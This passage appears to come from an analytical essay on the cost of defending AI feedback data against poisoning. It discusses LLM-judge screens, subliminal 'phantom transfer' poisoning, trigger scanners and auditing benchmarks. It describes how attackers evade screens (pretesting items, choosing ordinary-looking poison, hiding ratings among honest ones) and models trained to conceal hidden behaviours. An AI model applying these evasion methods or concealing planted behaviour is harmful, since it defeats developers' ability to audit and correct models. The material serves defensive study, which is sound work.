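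An attacker can lower the screen's sensitivity by choosing items that look ordinary, such as close calls or prompts with natural triggers. The false-alarm rate is 1% throughout the table. The figures in the last column are for a developer who deletes everything the screen flags and an attack that needs 250 items to get past the screen.

| Sensitivity | Poisoned items flagged, out of 250 | Checks of flagged items to find one | Items the attacker must plant |
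|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 225 | 136 | 2,500 |
| 50% | 125 | 243 | 500 |
| 10% | 25 | 1,200 | 278 |
| 1% | 2 or 3 | More than the whole list | 253 |

At 1% sensitivity, the screen flags poisoned and honest items equally often, so the flagged list is no better than a random sample. Even at 90% sensitivity, an attacker can offset the deletion of flagged items by submitting ten times as many poisoned ones. Deleting the flagged items would also remove about 10,000 honest items, which would cost the developer between $10,000 and $100,000 to replace.

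Real screens may have false-alarm rates far above 1%. A screen with the 80% sensitivity and 34% false-alarm rate from the length test would flag about 336,000 of the million items, 200 of them poisoned. Finding a poisoned item would then take about 5,000 checks, less than half as many as a random audit would need.

Human labour also grows with the dataset. If 100 million items contain the same 250 poisoned ones, the 90% screen flags about a million items, and finding one poisoned item among them takes about 13,300 checks. That is one-ninetieth of what a random audit needs, but nearly 100 times what the same screen needs for a million items. To keep the work at 136 checks, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01%.

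### The price of the screen

Suppose the prompt, the two answers and the instructions total 1,500 tokens per item, and the judge replies with 50. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, includes an example price record from March 2025 of $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written. At those prices, screening a million items costs about $255.

A stronger judge may use more tokens because it reasons before answering. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science was 30 cents a question in January 2025 and had fallen to 0.04 cents within 18 months. If judging a comparison costs as much as answering one of those questions, a million comparisons cost $400 at the later price and 100 million cost $40,000. At the January 2025 price, a million would have cost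 $300,000.

Having people read the flagged items costs much more. At the earlier rate of $0.80 to $1.33 per check, reading all 10,200 would cost $8,200 to $13,600.

Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continues, a developer whose feedback grows tenfold in a year would pay about a quarter less to screen it than a year earlier. Other estimates of the fall are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates 5- to 10-fold a year, and Zhu's quality-adjusted index shows prices only about halving in a year.

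Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models use so many more tokens. A developer can therefore save a lot by keeping last year's judge, but may save nothing if they keep upgrading it to match better attackers.

Cheaper models also help the attacker. In the earlier example, hiding 200 false ratings on 20 accounts required 1,800 honest ratings, which cost up to $18 at a cent each. At four hundredths of a cent each, they cost $0.72. Using 20 old accounts is then cheaper than using 200 new ones if an account costs more than $0.004, and accounts sell for far more than that. An attacker can also test items on a similar judge first, for the same small sum per item, and submit only those that pass.

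### Poison that filters could not recognise

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied supervised training data rather than preference labels. They had one model write short answers to ordinary requests while favouring a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. They then deleted any answer that showed the preference openly. Other models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference, even models from a different company.

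The attack survived all 11 defences the team tried on the data, though not for every subject. One defence, a language-model judge given the target and an exact description of the attack, removed between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about the rate at which the filters flagged clean data. The basic versions of the filters caught every example of an older backdoor that used a strange word, so the filters were not simply badly built.

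Having another model paraphrase every answer weakened the effect in most cases but didn't remove it. GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 50% of tests after the researchers deleted a random tenth of the data, and in 44% after they paraphrased all of it. For GPT-4.1 mini and Reagan, the figure was 78% after the deletion and 24% after the paraphrasing. A classifier stopped the attack for only one of four subjects, even though it was trained on real samples of the poison, which an ordinary defender wouldn't have.

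However, this attack requires a lot of access. In most of the tests, every training example was poisoned. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean data, 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000. Success therefore depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, unlike in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A company that supplies a whole dataset could reach such a share, but annotators who only choose between answers could not carry out this attack because they don't write the text.

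The team did not test whether human reviewers would notice the poison. But a person reading one harmless answer at a time would probably do no better than the judge, because the preference seems to lie in slight patterns across thousands of answers.

### When the user knows more than the judge

A language-model screen treats a user's disagreement with the judge as a sign of error, but the user is sometimes right. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) examines written comments in which users tell a model what is wrong with its answer.

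A model inserted four kinds of error, such as swapping cause and effect, into good answers to 500 difficult questions, which gave 2,000 flawed answers. A large and a small model then tried to improve each one, with and without a simulated user comment. A repeat of the test used 1,000 real comments. The table shows how often each model fixed the problem.

| Model and data | Without the comment | With the comment |
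|---|---|---|
| Large model, inserted errors | 86% | 96% |
| Small model, inserted errors | 43% | 78% |
| Large model, real comments | 70% | 89% |
| Small model, real comments | 26% | 53% |

The researchers then selected the cases where only the version written with the comment fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which version was better. For the large model's answers, the judge chose the corrected version in 55% of cases with inserted errors and 34% of cases with real comments. For the small model's answers, the figures were 81% and 54%. Some of the remaining verdicts were ties rather than choices of the uncorrected version.

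The results with inserted errors are more reliable because human annotators agreed closely with the automatic test of whether an answer had fixed the problem. They agreed with it only weakly on the real comments.

When the large model judged the small model's answers, it chose the corrected version 88% of the time for errors it could fix unaided, but 72% for errors it could fix only with a comment. A screen based on such a model is therefore least reliable on feedback that would teach the model something new.

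Suppose 10,000 of a million items are corrections of this kind, and the developer deletes every item on which the judge doesn't rate the user as right. If the judge rates the user as right in 55% of the corrections, the developer loses 4,500 of them. False claims about obscure subjects look much like these corrections, because in both cases a user contradicts the model where it lacks the relevant knowledge. A stricter screen removes more of both. Sending disputed items to a human expert would save the corrections, but the expert would have to know the subject, and a lawyer's half-hour check costs $200.

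### Testing the finished model

A developer can test the trained model instead of the feedback. The cost then depends on the number of behaviours tested rather than on n, and an attack that failed to affect the model no longer matters. However, the tester has to guess which behaviours to test.

In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) tried this on Llama models trained with 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The trigger was a particular task, such as writing a short verse, and the poison made a model insert a chosen word, sentence or kind of thing whenever it performed that task. The poisoned examples were again supervised training data.

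The test compares the model before and after training. It measures how much training changed the model's next-word probabilities on each of 141 tasks. For the three tasks with the largest changes, it collects 90 answers from each version of the model. It reports poisoning if any word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the trained model's answers and in none of the original's.

The test identified the correct task for 56 of 108 poisoned models and wrongly flagged one of 30 clean ones. Many of the attacks it missed had barely worked. It found 45 of the 53 attacks that produced the planted content at least 60% of the time. Generating one model's answers for a task took 2.3 minutes on a graphics processor, so running the three tasks on both versions of the model would take about 14 minutes.

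When the target task was missing from the list, the test passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. For the other eight, it detected planted content but identified the wrong task. Searching all 141 tasks for suspicious phrases, instead of only the top three, took about 31 times as long and flagged 21 of the 30 clean models.

More varied training data also made the target harder to find. When Sun and colleagues drew the clean examples from 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20, the test identified the right task in at most 2 of 12 models, down from 8. Extending the shortlist to ten tasks brought the number back to 8 but required generating 3.3 times as much text. A larger feedback dataset usually covers more subjects, so the cost of testing may grow somewhat with n after all.

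### Searching for an unknown trigger

Trying every possible trigger to find a backdoor with a fixed one quickly becomes too expensive as the trigger gets longer. If each test costs $0.0004, trying each of 50,000 words costs $20 and would probably expose a trigger like "SUDO". Trying every pair of words costs $1 million, and trying every sequence of three costs $50 billion.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced a scanner that avoids this search. The scanner gets the model to reproduce text memorised in training, picks out suspicious fragments, and ranks them by how the model responds to them (The Hacker News, 2026). It needs access to the model's internal workings, which a developer testing its own model has.

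The scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With only 13 clean models, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

Recovering poison from a trained model's outputs works only if the model has memorised the poison and can reproduce it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 unprompted outputs from a model with a hidden obsession with Harry Potter was related to it. Preference training may leave even less to find, because it teaches a model which answers to favour, not to reproduce the prompts that contain the trigger.

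An automated investigator can also question the model without a list of tasks or triggers. *AuditBench* (2026) describes 56 models built with hidden behaviours to test such investigators. The investigators' success varied greatly with the training method. Behaviours learned from example conversations were harder to uncover than those learned from documents, and training the models not to confess made uncovering them harder still.

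Draganov and colleagues also asked each of their poisoned models about its favourite things and its loyalties, and had GPT-5 judge the replies. GPT-5 found something wrong in every test of models with the simple pro-Reagan preference, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. They also trained models to favour Catholicism only when a prompt hinted at Reagan. For these, GPT-5 found something wrong in 0% to 80% of tests, depending on the model, and its explanations never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism.
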